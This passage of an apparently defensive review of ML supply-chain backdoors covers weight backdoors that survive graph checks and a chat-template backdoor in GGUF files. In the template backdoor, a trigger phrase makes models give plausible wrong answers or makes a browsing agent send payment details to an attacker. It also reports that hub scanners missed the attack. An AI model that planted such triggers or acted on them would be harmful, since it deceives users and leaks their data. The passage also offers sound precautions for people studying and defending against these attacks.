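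The researchers then compared the exported graph of an attacked ResNet-18 with that of a clean one. Both had 49 operations, 42 stored arrays and a file size of 42.65 megabytes. A graph check would pass the attacked model, and rightly, because the backdoor is in the weights. The result is a limit on what graph checks cover rather than a way of fooling them. (Another attack in the same paper hides the victim's training settings in the weights. According to one passage, it adds seven operations to the exported graph, so a comparison might catch that one.)

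A user who discards all the weights and retrains with the same extension and the same poisoned image will get the backdoor back. Signing the extension doesn't help if its author is the attacker. Five malware scanners found nothing that identified the extension as malicious, and the researchers note that the scanners' public rules don't cover this type of attack.

In language models, a graph check also misses the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. A GGUF file includes a chat template, and the software runs it every time someone sends a message. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to such templates. If the user's message contains a certain phrase, the altered template gives the model a hidden instruction. Otherwise it produces exactly the same text as the original.

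The researchers tested this attack on 18 models from seven families. One hidden instruction told the model to answer factual questions with plausible mistakes. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present, and changed by about two percentage points or less without it. With the trigger, the largest Llama model got almost every answer wrong, while a small Qwen model still answered 68% correctly. In a separate trial, a web-browsing agent with an altered template completed all four purchases as normal, but each time it also sent the (fictitious) payment details to the researchers' server.

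The researchers uploaded several of these files to Hugging Face, whose checks include scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. The scanners raised no warning because they check for malware and unsafe code, and the template contained only ordinary text processing. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that this was not a vulnerability in its system and that it planned no immediate change. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

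The template attack leaves the network's operations unchanged, so it is not an architectural backdoor. But it lets the attacker choose what the model does while keeping the reply relevant to the conversation, which architectural attacks on language models have struggled to do. It needs only a model that follows instructions, whereas the steering attacks needed a direction calculated from one model's weights. It would presumably survive fine-tuning, and even retraining from scratch, if the user kept the template and the new model followed instructions as well as the old one. An attacker who wants to control a chatbot's answers may therefore have little reason to alter its architecture.

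The template is easier to check, though, because it is readable text. A user can compare it with the template from the model's original developer, or simply use that one instead. Fogel and colleagues object that many companies customise their templates for good reasons, so a platform that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms. But reviewing the templates seems manageable, judging by their own figures. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, an average of about 575 files per template. A hub could review those templates once and then check only new ones.

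### One firm's choice

A manufacturer might want a model to sort photographs of machine parts into "sound" and "damaged". A dishonest supplier might want that model to label its damaged parts "sound" if they have a certain sticker. The manufacturer has enough labelled photographs to train a small image classifier, and it can train a model from scratch with copied code, fine-tune a downloaded model or run an exported file.

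| Choice | Main precaution | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain copied code | Take the network's definition from a well-known library | Poisoned photographs, malicious training software, the compiler |
| Fine-tune a downloaded model | Load only the weights, into the library's implementation | The same, and a backdoor in the downloaded weights |
| Run an exported file | Export the model again from reviewed source code and compare the graphs | A backdoor in the file's weights, the runtime, the compiler |

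Retraining the copied code does not remove an altered pooling layer, so the firm should use the library's version of the network instead. If the copied design has no trusted version, someone has to read every operation that handles the raw image or the final output, as Langford's group suggested. The weight sandbox might also help.

The firm should then check its photographs. If the supplier provided some of them, it could have put stickers on damaged parts and labelled them as sound, which is an ordinary BadNets attack. That is far easier here than an architectural backdoor, which would require the supplier to write a trigger detector and guess which piece of code the firm was going to copy.

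Fine-tuning a downloaded model takes less computing and fewer photographs than training one from scratch. Loading a safetensors file into the library's own implementation avoids using the uploader's code and graph, so an architectural backdoor doesn't get in. A backdoor in the weights might, and without knowing the trigger the firm can't tell whether fine-tuning has removed it. A signature from a reputable publisher makes it less likely that a stranger has changed the weights, but the firm still depends on the publisher's own care.

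The exported file is the quickest option and gives the firm the least control. The graph and the weights come from the same person, who knows which output means "sound" and can build a targeted backdoor. Comparing the file with a fresh export would reveal added operations, provided the source code is clean, but it wouldn't check the weights, which the firm isn't planning to train. If the file came with a scanner's warning, the firm should ask for an explanation, but neither a warning nor a clean scan would be conclusive. If the firm also ran the model for other companies in shared batches, it could use the batch isolation checker to rule out leaks between them.

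Whatever it chooses, the firm should repeat its accuracy tests, running the compiled model on the hardware it will use. These tests would catch ordinary compilation errors, but they would find a backdoor only if the test images happened to include a trigger.

For a classifier this small, retraining the library's version from scratch is the best choice because it costs little and removes both the supplier's architecture and weights. The firm could not afford to retrain a large language model, so the sensible option there would be to fine-tune the original developer's weights and use that developer's chat template. The exported file makes sense mainly when the firm already trusts whoever made it, or can train and export the model itself.
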